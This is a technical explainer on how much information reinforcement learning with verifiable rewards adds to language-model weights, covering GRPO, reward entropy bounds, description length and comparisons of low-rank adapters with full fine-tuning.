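# Evidence that reinforcement learning on language models changes little information in the weights

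## How reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model, and four ways to measure what it changes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by having a program check each answer and using the score as the only feedback. Developers have used it since 2024 to make models much better at mathematics and programming. Yet researchers have obtained large improvements from a single practice problem and, in some models, from random rewards. They have also matched the results of ordinary training while adjusting only a small number of parameters, and found that most of a model's stored weights were identical before and after a run. Some researchers infer that the training adds little information and mainly brings out abilities the model already had. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters trained on mathematics, so it may not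 carry over to the largest systems or to other tasks.

### From predicting text to checking answers

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine the probabilities. A "7B" model has about seven billion weights.

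In pretraining, an optimizer sets the model's weights by working through a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusting them to make the actual next token more probable. The Qwen models were pretrained on up to 36 trillion tokens, according to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues with the same objective on a much smaller set of example responses. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models on written solutions to school math problems, minimizing the prediction error over all the training tokens. A 200-token solution therefore supplies 200 targets.

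In RLVR, the model writes its own solutions instead of learning from example responses. A program then compares the final answer with the known one or, for code, runs a set of tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, introduced the name RLVR. Its reward was 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, while most later work uses 1 and 0. This check replaced a reward model, a second neural network that developers train to score responses, typically by how well people would like them.

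In the best-known demonstration, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without SFT first, and rewarded only correct final answers and a required layout. Each training step used 32 problems with 16 responses to each. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses, the model's accuracy on a 2024 competition exam had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Other developers start from a model that has already been through SFT. In either case, "base model" here means the model just before the reinforcement learning under discussion.

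### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used by DeepSeek and in most of the experiments on small models. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network of comparable size to estimate how well a response is likely to score. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average score of several responses to the same problem.

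For a single problem x, a step runs as follows:

1. The model writes a group of G responses y₁, …, y_G. Each one is a rollout.
2. The checker gives each rollout a reward rᵢ, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm computes the group's mean reward μ and standard deviation σ, and from them each rollout's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ.
4. The optimizer moves the weights a small distance in the direction g = (1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), where π(yᵢ | x) is the probability the model assigns to the whole rollout and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights.

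The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the advantage multiplies every token's term equally. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) states in a formal remark that a token's advantage equals the advantage of its response and does not depend on the token's position. If the final answer was right, a decisive insight, a comma and a harmless mistake are all reinforced equally. Training can therefore separate useful tokens from useless ones only by averaging over many rollouts.

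Suppose three of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward μ is 3/8 = 0.375. Because each reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)) = √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero. The update makes each token in a correct rollout more probable in its context and each token in a wrong rollout less probable, except where correct and wrong rollouts share a context and the effects partly cancel.

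| Correct rollouts out of 8 | σ | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all eight rollouts are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero. σ is also zero, which strictly leaves the advantage undefined, but in practice software adds a tiny constant to the denominator. The advantage is then zero, and the group produces no gradient. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove more generally that g equals σ times the difference between the average gradient of the correct rollouts and that of the wrong ones. They also show that if the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts will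 be all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. This is about 66% for a group of eight on a problem the model solves 5% of the time. For a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, they calculate that 44% would give no gradient at a group size of eight, and 17% at a group size of 64.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by σ. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping the division because it gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always or nearly never solves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that without the division, a lone success on a hard problem, arguably the most useful event in training, counts for less. The full GRPO objective also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model and a limit, called clipping, on how far an update can shift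 a token's probability.

Shao and colleagues write SFT and GRPO as one formula, a sum over tokens of a coefficient times the gradient of that token's log-probability. In SFT the coefficient is always 1 and the text comes from outside the model, so training can push directly toward a solution that the model would almost never have written. In GRPO the coefficient is essentially the advantage and the text is the model's own, so training can directly reinforce only what the model has just produced. But all responses share the same weights, so each GRPO update also shifts the probabilities of text the model didn't sample, and thousands of small updates can add up to a large change.

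### Tests, scores and model families

Most of the measurements use three sets of problems. GSM8K, released by Cobbe and colleagues, has about 7,500 training and 1,000 test problems at school level, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH has harder problems, drawn from competitions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an OpenAI study, moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into its training set and kept a uniform random sample of 500 for evaluation. That sample, called MATH-500, is the usual test set. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour paper for strong secondary-school students, with 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A year's two papers contain only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences on AIME mean little unless the experimenters averaged over many attempts.

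The simplest score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. Drawing exactly k responses gives a noisy estimate, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k responses picked from the n are all wrong. For the group of eight with three correct, pass@1 is 0.375 and pass@4 is 1 − 5/70, or about 0.93.

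The two scores can move in opposite directions. On a test of two problems, a model that solves each with probability 0.1 on each attempt has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@64 of nearly 100%. If training leaves it solving one problem every time and the other never, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@64 falls to 50%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses pass@k at large k to measure which problems a model can solve at all.

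Pass@k can count lucky guesses as successes. A thousand uniformly random guesses would include the correct answer to a given AIME question with probability 63%. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions. Of the 25 GSM8K problems that their base model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one correct answer supported by sound reasoning. For AIME problems solved equally rarely, the figure was 5 of 6, after they excluded one ambiguous case. The check supports using pass@k on these problems, though the AIME sample is tiny.

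Accuracy registers only whether final answers change. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one model's probabilities have moved from another's. For a single next token it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)],

with the sum running over all possible tokens v, P the trained model's probabilities and Q the base model's. It is zero only when the two agree everywhere. If the base model splits its probability evenly between two continuations and the trained model splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. Over a whole response the expected values for the single tokens add up, so a tiny average per token can still amount to a large shift across several thousand tokens.

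GRPO also usually uses KL divergence to penalize drift from the reference copy. The strength of this penalty varies a great deal. Shao and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and a fresh reference copy every 400 steps. A penalty that weak does not tightly limit the total drift when the reference keeps changing.

The models in these experiments come mostly from three families: Qwen from Alibaba, Llama from Meta, and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, which also publishes its training data. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports a test of base models, including Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, on 500 MATH questions. All of them could already solve some mathematics before any reinforcement learning, though some could solve more than others. The families also respond differently to training. Wu and colleagues note that several methods with little or no correct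 feedback raise the scores of Qwen2.5 but not those of Llama or OLMo. A result from Qwen alone may therefore reflect how Alibaba pretrained the model more than how reinforcement learning works.

### Four meanings of "little information"

The claim that reinforcement learning changes little can refer to at least four quantities. Much of the confusion arises because people treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

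**Bits supplied by the reward.** A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, however long the rollout. The model's outputs can still change a lot when the reward carries little information about correctness. Chen and colleagues define a random reward as a fair coin flip independent of the response, so it carries no information about which answers are right. The optimizer still changes the weights whenever the rewards within a group differ, because the advantages are then nonzero. With eight responses per group, all the rewards agree in only one group in 128 on average.

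**Parameters or bytes sufficient to reproduce the gain.** The experimenter freezes the model, trains a small addition to it, and looks for the smallest addition that scores as well as ordinary training. The size of that addition is an upper limit on what the gain requires, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary run writes into the weights. A small addition can also change many weights. For example, a low-rank adapter with 8,192 trainable numbers can alter all 16.8 million entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

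**Stored weights that differ** are the entries that are not identical before and after training. Their count depends on the number format, since rounding can erase a small change. A small share of changed weights can still be a lot of data. If 90% of a 7B model's weights stayed the same, the other 700 million would take up 1.4 gigabytes at two bytes each, plus the space needed to record their positions.

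**Change in the model's outputs.** KL divergence measures how much the model's outputs change, and pass@1 and pass@k capture the part of that change that affects answers. The weights can change a great deal without changing the outputs. For example, reordering a layer's internal units along with their connections changes the position of almost every weight in the layer but leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same. Output change also doesn't reliably show how much reward a model has gained. In the experiments of *Tulu 3*, a weaker and a stronger starting model reached the same level of reward on GSM8K training problems, but the weaker one ended with a larger KL divergence from its starting point.

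## How many bits the reward supplies

During SFT, every token of an example solution is a target, whereas during RLVR a rollout of several thousand tokens receives a single reward. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by John Schulman and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, expresses this difference in bits. Their experiments had shown that LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to a frozen model, could match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. The bit count offers an explanation, since the rewards supply so little information that even a tiny adapter has room for it.

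### One verdict per rollout

In SFT, a token to which the model gave probability q supplies −log₂ q bits, which is one bit at 50% and about 0.014 bits at 99%. Thinking Machines puts the usual average at around one bit per token, so a 200-token solution supplies about 200 bits. A model needs that many bits to memorize the text exactly, but fewer to learn to solve similar problems.

For reinforcement learning, the article assumes that each rollout supplies one bit. Its run on MATH used about 10,000 problems with 32 samples each, which gives 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without SFT, used 5.3 million rollouts, which give at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes. The smallest standard adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about three million parameters. Earlier researchers measured a storage capacity of two bits per parameter on synthetic data, and at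 that rate the adapter could hold about six million bits.

With rollouts thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning absorbs roughly a thousandth as much information per token as SFT, by the article's estimate. The gap per run can be much smaller because reinforcement learning uses many more responses. SFT on ten thousand written solutions of 200 tokens each would supply about two million bits, only six times the total for the MATH run.

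One bit per rollout is itself a maximum. A verdict supplies a full bit only if right and wrong are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is the binary entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

| Pass rate | Bits from a correct verdict | Bits from a wrong verdict | Average, H(p) | Total for 320,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 320,000 |
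| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 150,000 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 26,000 |

At a 1% pass rate, a success is very informative, but 99 rollouts in 100 fail, and each failure provides almost no information. The average is only 0.08 bits per rollout. The formula is symmetric, so a 99% pass rate gives the same average, and a model that never succeeds gets no information from the reward.

Verdicts on rollouts for the same problem also carry overlapping information. If two rollouts end in the same answer, the second verdict adds nothing. If a problem has one correct answer and its 32 rollouts end in 32 different answers, the checker can return only 33 patterns of verdicts, because either one of the 32 is right or none is. That is at most log₂ 33 ≈ 5 bits per problem, or about 50,000 bits for all 10,000 problems. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 whole numbers, so any number of rollouts can supply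 at most about 10 bits about it.

### What the final weights can contain about the answers

The count becomes an exact bound when the other inputs to a run are held fixed. Let θ₀ be the base model, X the prompts, and U all the random numbers the software uses to sample and to order the data. Let S be the list of correct answers and r₁, …, r_N the rewards.

The model generates its first rollouts from θ₀, X and U alone, without access to S. The checker compares them with S and returns the rewards. The optimizer computes new weights from the rollouts and the rewards, the new weights generate the next rollouts, and the cycle repeats. The answers therefore affect the final weights θ_N only through the rewards, and

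I(θ_N ; S | θ₀, X, U) ≤ H(r₁, …, r_N | θ₀, X, U) ≤ H(r₁) + … + H(r_N) ≤ N bits.

The left side is the mutual information, which is how much seeing the final weights would reduce, on average, the uncertainty about the answers for someone who already knew θ₀, X and U. The first inequality holds because no calculation on the rewards can add information about the answers. The second holds because overlap between rewards can only lower their combined entropy, and the third because a right-or-wrong reward has at most one bit of entropy.

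Thinking Machines derives a similar bound for a single update. The model samples the rollout before it is graded, so the advantage is the only part of the update that depends on the unknown reward function. The update therefore carries no more information about that function than the entropy of the advantage, which is at most log₂ B bits if the advantage can take B values. In GRPO, a rollout's advantage also depends on how the rest of its group scored. But if a group has eight rollouts, each graded pass or fail, those eight grades determine all eight advantages, so the group supplies at most eight bits.

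The bound holds only if the rewards are the only source of new information during training. If a developer picks the best of seven learning rates by comparing scores, the choice can add up to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits. A finer reward, such as the share of unit tests that a program passes, raises the bound. The article also notes that the figure of one bit per episode may apply only to policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO. An algorithm that trains a model to predict its environment could extract far more information from each episode. The bound also excludes any answers that the model memorized during pretraining, because it takes the base model as given.

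### What the bound leaves open

A one-bit reward can determine whether the optimizer adds a vector to the weights or subtracts it. For an 8B model, that vector has eight billion entries, all of which may be nonzero, so that one bit can set the direction in which every weight moves.

The weights also store sampling noise. Two runs with different random seeds produce different rollouts and end with different weights, even if they receive the same sequence of rewards. If each token in a 1,000-token rollout involves one bit of random choice, the gradient depends on 1,000 random bits as well as the one-bit reward. The final weights can therefore hold far more than the N bits from the rewards, but the excess contains no information about the answers.

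In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) used SFT to train an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on math questions with correct final answers but reasoning taken from other questions. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they compressed the adapter, discarding most of its data without any retraining, accuracy rose to 82.9%, above the original model, which shows that much of what the adapter stored was harmful.

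A limit of 320,000 bits is also far too loose to rule out that a model learned something new. It equals 40 kilobytes, or roughly 7,000 words of plain text, which is enough for a compact manual of problem-solving techniques. Rewards don't supply information in that form, though, and the optimizer may not use most of it.

### Description length relative to the base model

These bits are better understood as the length of a message that would specify the trained model to someone who already has the base model. The rewards are one such message. Someone who also has the prompts, the training code and the random seeds can use a list of 320,000 verdicts to repeat the MATH run and arrive at the same weights, provided that the hardware reproduces every calculation exactly. The list takes up 40 kilobytes. The weights take up 16 gigabytes, but almost everything in them comes from the base model or the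 seeds.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for supervised training. Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and agree on a training procedure. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the labels. She sends the first label in a code based on the model's predictions, so a label to which the model assigns high probability takes few bits. Both then train on that label, which keeps their copies identical, and she sends the next. At the end Bob has the trained model without having received any weights from Alice.

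Some of the bits that Alice sends describe individual labels and are of no use for new questions. To remove these, Donoway and colleagues define excess description length as

EDL = (total bits sent) − n × (average bits per new label under the final model),

where n is the number of training examples. Suppose the labels are random, with k equally likely values. Alice sends about n log₂ k bits, and new labels still cost log₂ k bits each after training, so the EDL is zero. The model may have memorized the whole training set, but it has learned nothing that generalizes.

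A short message can have a large effect if the base model already contains the behavior that the message selects. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example may be enough to show which kind of reply the user wants, and the model can already add. Similarly, ten bits can pick one of 1,024 equally likely strategies, however complicated each one is, because the message only has to identify a strategy that the base model already contains.

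Donoway and colleagues also argue that one binary label can supply more than one bit about the underlying rule. This is true of a surprising label, but a binary label supplies at most one bit on average. Suppose only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes" for some question. A "yes" removes ten bits of uncertainty, but the probability of that answer is only 1/1,024. Averaged over both answers, the label supplies about 0.011 bits, which is the entropy for a pass rate of 1/1,024. An example is reliably informative only if it divides the plausible rules into groups of similar probability.

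Measurements on supervised data support the idea that the number of bits training must supply depends on the base model as well as the dataset. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that uses EDL, reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of its maximum performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more bits. David and colleagues measured the smallest compressed adapter that kept 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning. Its size for the same dataset differed substantially between base models, and which of two datasets needed more bits could also change from one model to another.

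Short descriptions also have a practical use in reinforcement learning. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn the length of an update into a guarantee about new problems. If C bits describe the update, there are m training problems, and the experimenters score n responses to each, then with probability 1 − δ the true accuracy is no lower than the measured accuracy minus

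(1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m].

The guarantee is stronger for updates with shorter descriptions because few short descriptions exist, so a high score from one of them is unlikely to be due to chance. With the dataset's 456,285 math problems, 64 responses to each and δ = 0.05, a 6,000-bit update would lower the guarantee by about 8 percentage points, while a 320,000-bit update would lower it by about 55, leaving little or no guarantee.

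To get short updates, Zhu and colleagues first trained an ordinary adapter for Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning. They then trained a far smaller adapter to imitate it token by token, and rounded each of the smaller adapter's parameters to one of five values, or about 2.3 bits. The small adapters kept 84–97% of the first adapter's performance in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. In all four areas, their guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's measured accuracy. This shows that a short update can reproduce most of the gain, but not that the original run's update contained so little information, since the small adapter learned from one that had already been trained. When Zhu and colleagues trained the small adapter directly with reinforcement learning, its guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average.

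### Fewer bits than pretraining, but aimed at the task

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information reinforcement learning and pretraining supply. He estimated that each token supplies about three bits during most of pretraining. A reasoning model that writes more than 10,000 tokens before each reward gets less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, and on long software tasks the figure may be less than one bit per million. Overall, he estimated that reinforcement learning supplies 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining. These are rough estimates, partly because the leading companies don't publish the lengths of their rollouts. Ord also cautions that he is comparing the most a model could learn, not what it actually learns, and that much of the text on the internet is of little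 value.

The opposing view rests on that last caveat. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, points out that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which pretraining cannot. It attributes this to the reward being exactly about the task at hand, while most of the bits in pretraining are about the wording of unrelated text. If so, reinforcement learning would work well only when the base model needs to change by a few bits, and could not teach a language from scratch.

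As weaker evidence, the post also notes that SFT on a model's own successful responses works less well than reinforcement learning, even though SFT has a target at every token. But the model generated those tokens itself, and the correct answers affect only which responses pass the filter, so SFT on filtered responses is also limited to one bit per rollout. The comparison shows that reinforcement learning makes better use of the verdicts, not that a method can do better with fewer bits.

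Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make the argument more precisely in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. With k rollouts per prompt, reinforcement learning presents far more text than SFT does, but the useful information is at most k times the entropy of one reward. They argue that this smaller signal is cleaner, because features of a response that help to solve the problem correlate with high rewards and irrelevant features don't. Over many samples, the useful part accumulates and the rest cancels out. SFT has no reward to separate the two, so the model has to fit a written solution's choice of words as closely as its mathematics, which uses up capacity.

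Morris and colleagues hypothesize that this cleaner signal is why reinforcement learning did much better than SFT when they trained only 13 parameters. However, the signal separates from the noise only over many rollouts, because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. A run may therefore need hundreds of thousands of rollouts to use a few kilobytes of information.

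## Low-rank adapters that match full fine-tuning

If the rewards in a run supply only a few hundred thousand bits, a small set of trainable parameters should be able to hold everything the model learns from them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can test this because the experimenter chooses how many parameters to train.

### How an adapter changes a weight matrix

Most of a language model's weights are entries of large matrices. A matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. LoRA replaces W with

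W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

where B has d_out rows and r columns, A has r rows and d_in columns, and α is a constant, often 32. The optimizer adjusts only A and B. A starts with small random entries and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and training begins from exactly the base model. Afterwards, software can add (α/r)BA to W, and the resulting model is no larger than the original.

The number r is the adapter's rank. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. The adapter computes the dot product of a and x, which is one number, and adds b to the output in proportion to that number. If b = (1, 2) and a = (3, −1), for example, their product is a matrix with rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). All four entries are nonzero, but the adapter can only move the output along b. An adapter of rank r has r such pairs, so it can move the output in up to r independent directions.

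Full fine-tuning adjusts all d_out × d_in entries of W, while a rank-r adapter trains r(d_out + d_in) numbers. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has four attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and three larger MLP matrices, which process each token separately.

| Matrices in one layer | Dimensions of each | Weights in each | Rank-1 adapter for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: query and output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 8,192 |
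| Attention: key and value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 5,120 |
| MLP: gate, up and down | 14,336 × 4,096, or the reverse | 58.7 million | 18,432 |

That makes 81,920 adapter numbers per layer, or 2.62 million for all 32 layers. The adapter for the final matrix, which produces the next-token scores, adds 0.13 million. The total is about 2.75 million, or 0.03% of the model's eight billion weights. Thinking Machines rounds the total to three million.

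The factor 1/r makes the initial learning speed independent of the adapter's rank. BA is a sum of r column-times-row products, the first training step has the same expected effect on each, and dividing by r turns the sum into an average. The early learning curves for different ranks were so close that the researchers worried a bug was making the software ignore the rank setting.

### Rank 1 against full fine-tuning

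Thinking Machines compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 1 to 512. The two methods work best at different learning rates (the learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights), so the researchers tried a range of rates for every condition and compared the best results.

The reinforcement learning experiments trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on GSM8K and on MATH, using a simple algorithm that, like GRPO, subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward. They used Llama rather than Qwen because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves its performance on mathematics. On both datasets, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did.

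A larger experiment used Qwen3-8B-Base and DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 problems that are generally harder than those in MATH. When each used its best learning rate, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning progressed almost identically in training and scored similarly on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. With both methods, responses grew longer and the models began to backtrack and check their own work. The researchers capped responses at 8,192 tokens, which kept performance below what longer reasoning would allow.

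These comparisons show a match only to within the noise of reinforcement learning, which can hide a difference of a point or two. They are also an easy test of the bit count, since even a rank-1 adapter can store far more information than the rewards in the MATH run could provide. The article predicts that LoRA could also reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but that run was far longer and its model far larger than any in these experiments.

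### Where supervised fine-tuning runs out of capacity

SFT gave a different result. The team trained Llama models for one pass through the Tulu 3 instruction data and part of OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset, and measured how well the models predicted the text. High-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning throughout. Lower-rank adapters matched it at first, then improved more slowly from a point that depended on their rank.

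Storage capacity would explain this pattern. If an adapter stores two bits per parameter and each token supplies one bit, a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B would be full after about 5.5 million tokens of SFT, or 27,500 solutions of 200 tokens each. This assumes the model stores every bit it receives, so in practice the adapter should take longer to fill.

Other comparisons also show that SFT can need a high rank. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarizes experiments by Biderman and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning in both instruction tuning and continued pretraining. Rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning.

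Limited capacity doesn't explain every LoRA failure, though. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned to handle insurance claims from 2,700 example conversations. A rank-128 adapter scored 2.10 for task success, compared with 4.47 for full fine-tuning. That adapter has about 350 million parameters and could store about 700 million bits, so the conversations would have to average about 260,000 tokens each to fill it. More likely, the adapter was hard to train. Thinking Machines found a related problem in SFT with large batches, where LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning by an amount that didn't depend on rank. Its researchers suspect that a product of two matrices is harder to optimize than a single matrix.

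### Which layers to adapt, and how fast to train

LoRA matched full fine-tuning only when the adapters covered the MLP matrices. Many earlier users had adapted only the attention matrices, as the original LoRA paper recommended. In SFT on Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on attention did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP matrices, although both had roughly 250 million parameters. Attention-only adapters also did worse in reinforcement learning on MATH, and adding attention to an MLP adapter did not improve results further. The MLP matrices hold about 81% of the weights in each Llama layer. The article suggests that they therefore dominate the gradient, so an adapter without them cannot imitate full fine-tuning even at the start of training.

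The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, in both SFT and reinforcement learning. A fit to SFT runs on 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8. For runs of up to about 100 steps, a factor of 15 seemed to work better. Because the adapter's B matrix starts at zero, changes to its A matrix have almost no effect early on, and the adapter learns slowly until B has grown.

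The researchers have no adequate explanation for the factor of ten. Their theoretical estimate was the model's width divided by 2α, which for Llama-3.1-8B is 4,096/64 = 64. The factor matters when reading other comparisons, because giving both methods the same learning rate may handicap one of them.

### Replications and failures

Hugging Face describes a replication in the guide to its TRL training software. Its developers trained SmolLM3-3B on math problems for 500 steps, with a learning rate of 0.00001 for a rank-1 adapter and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning. The two reward curves matched, but they measured reward on training problems, so they don't establish that the two models did equally well on new ones. A smaller project, mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, also found that LoRA could match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, with a best learning rate about ten times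 that of full fine-tuning.

The most direct challenge comes from Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*. They took a 1.5B Qwen model that had already learned to reason by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's output and trained it on about 17,400 math problems for 1,024 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On six sets of math problems, standard LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning, and the rank-1 adapter did no better than the model before reinforcement learning. They concluded that reinforcement learning needs a minimum number of trainable parameters.

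Their printed averages are higher than the means of the six scores they list, so the table gives both.

| Model | Average as printed (%) | Mean of the six listed scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.3 | 36.3 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6 | 40.6 |

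The evidence for a minimum is weak. All methods used a learning rate of 0.00001, and the researchers tried lower rates for LoRA but not higher ones. Rank 32 also did worse than rank 16, which a shortage of parameters would not explain. The best method, DoRA, adds to LoRA one trainable number for each column of the matrix, which sets the column's length. It beat LoRA with almost the same number of parameters, so LoRA's problem was probably in the optimization. Full fine-tuning gained only 2.2 points by the recomputed means, so differences between the methods are hard to detect. On a 7B model, DoRA's printed lead over LoRA shrank to 0.2 points, but the researchers reported no full fine-tuning run for comparison.

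The later paper *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) found instead that accuracy fell at higher ranks. Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems. Accuracy was 79.3% at ranks 1 and 4, between 76% and 78% at ranks 8 to 32, and 73.1% at rank 64, but collapsed to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Training at rank 256 failed again with a second random seed, and neither larger batches nor larger groups of rollouts prevented the failure.

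The high-rank adapters had more capacity than the low-rank ones, so a lack of capacity can't explain why they failed. Thinking Machines saw no collapse, and Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to the combination of batch size, number of updates and learning-rate schedule. Their result supports the claim that rank 1 is enough for this model, but it also shows that a training recipe that works at one rank may fail at another.

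Kazakov and Javat's best LoRA runs on two other 8B base models, Llama-3.1 and Apertus, reached only 2.7% and 2.3%. More elaborate adapters reached at most 3.9%. The results were probably this low because the models solved so few of the hard problems that most groups of rollouts gave no gradient. But Kazakov and Javat ran full fine-tuning only on Qwen, so they cannot rule out that it would have done better on these two models.

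The evidence from larger models is less favorable to LoRA. *SRPO* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, using an algorithm called Self-Reflective Policy Optimization. On two benchmarks, adapters of rank 64 and 128 scored 1.1 to 3.7 points below full fine-tuning. The gap was slightly wider for the 32B model, and it was narrower at rank 128 than at rank 64. The algorithm is not plain GRPO, so the result may not apply to ordinary RLVR, but it gives reason to doubt that rank 1 suffices at every scale.

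There is less evidence on agents, which act over many steps. *TimeWarp* (2026) reports that LoRA did clearly worse than full fine-tuning at every rank when models learned to use websites. Those models learned by imitating recorded actions, a form of SFT, so the result doesn't establish how LoRA would do if the agents learned from rewards.

### Why full updates have nearly full rank

Full fine-tuning changed the weights of four models by matrices of nearly full rank, which seems to conflict with the success of rank-1 adapters. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights before training from the weights after it. For DeepSeekMath-7B, trained with GRPO, the differences had on average 99.4% of the maximum possible rank. The figures for three models trained with other methods were between 99.2% and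 99.8%.

Part of the answer is that rank counts directions regardless of their size. Singular value decomposition writes any change ΔW as a sum of rank-1 matrices,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each u is a direction in the layer's output, each v is a direction in its input, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the sizes. The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero, and a minute one counts as much as a large one. Even rounding can raise the rank. If a 16-bit format erases some entries of a rank-1 change and keeps others, the patchy matrix that remains will usually have a much higher rank.

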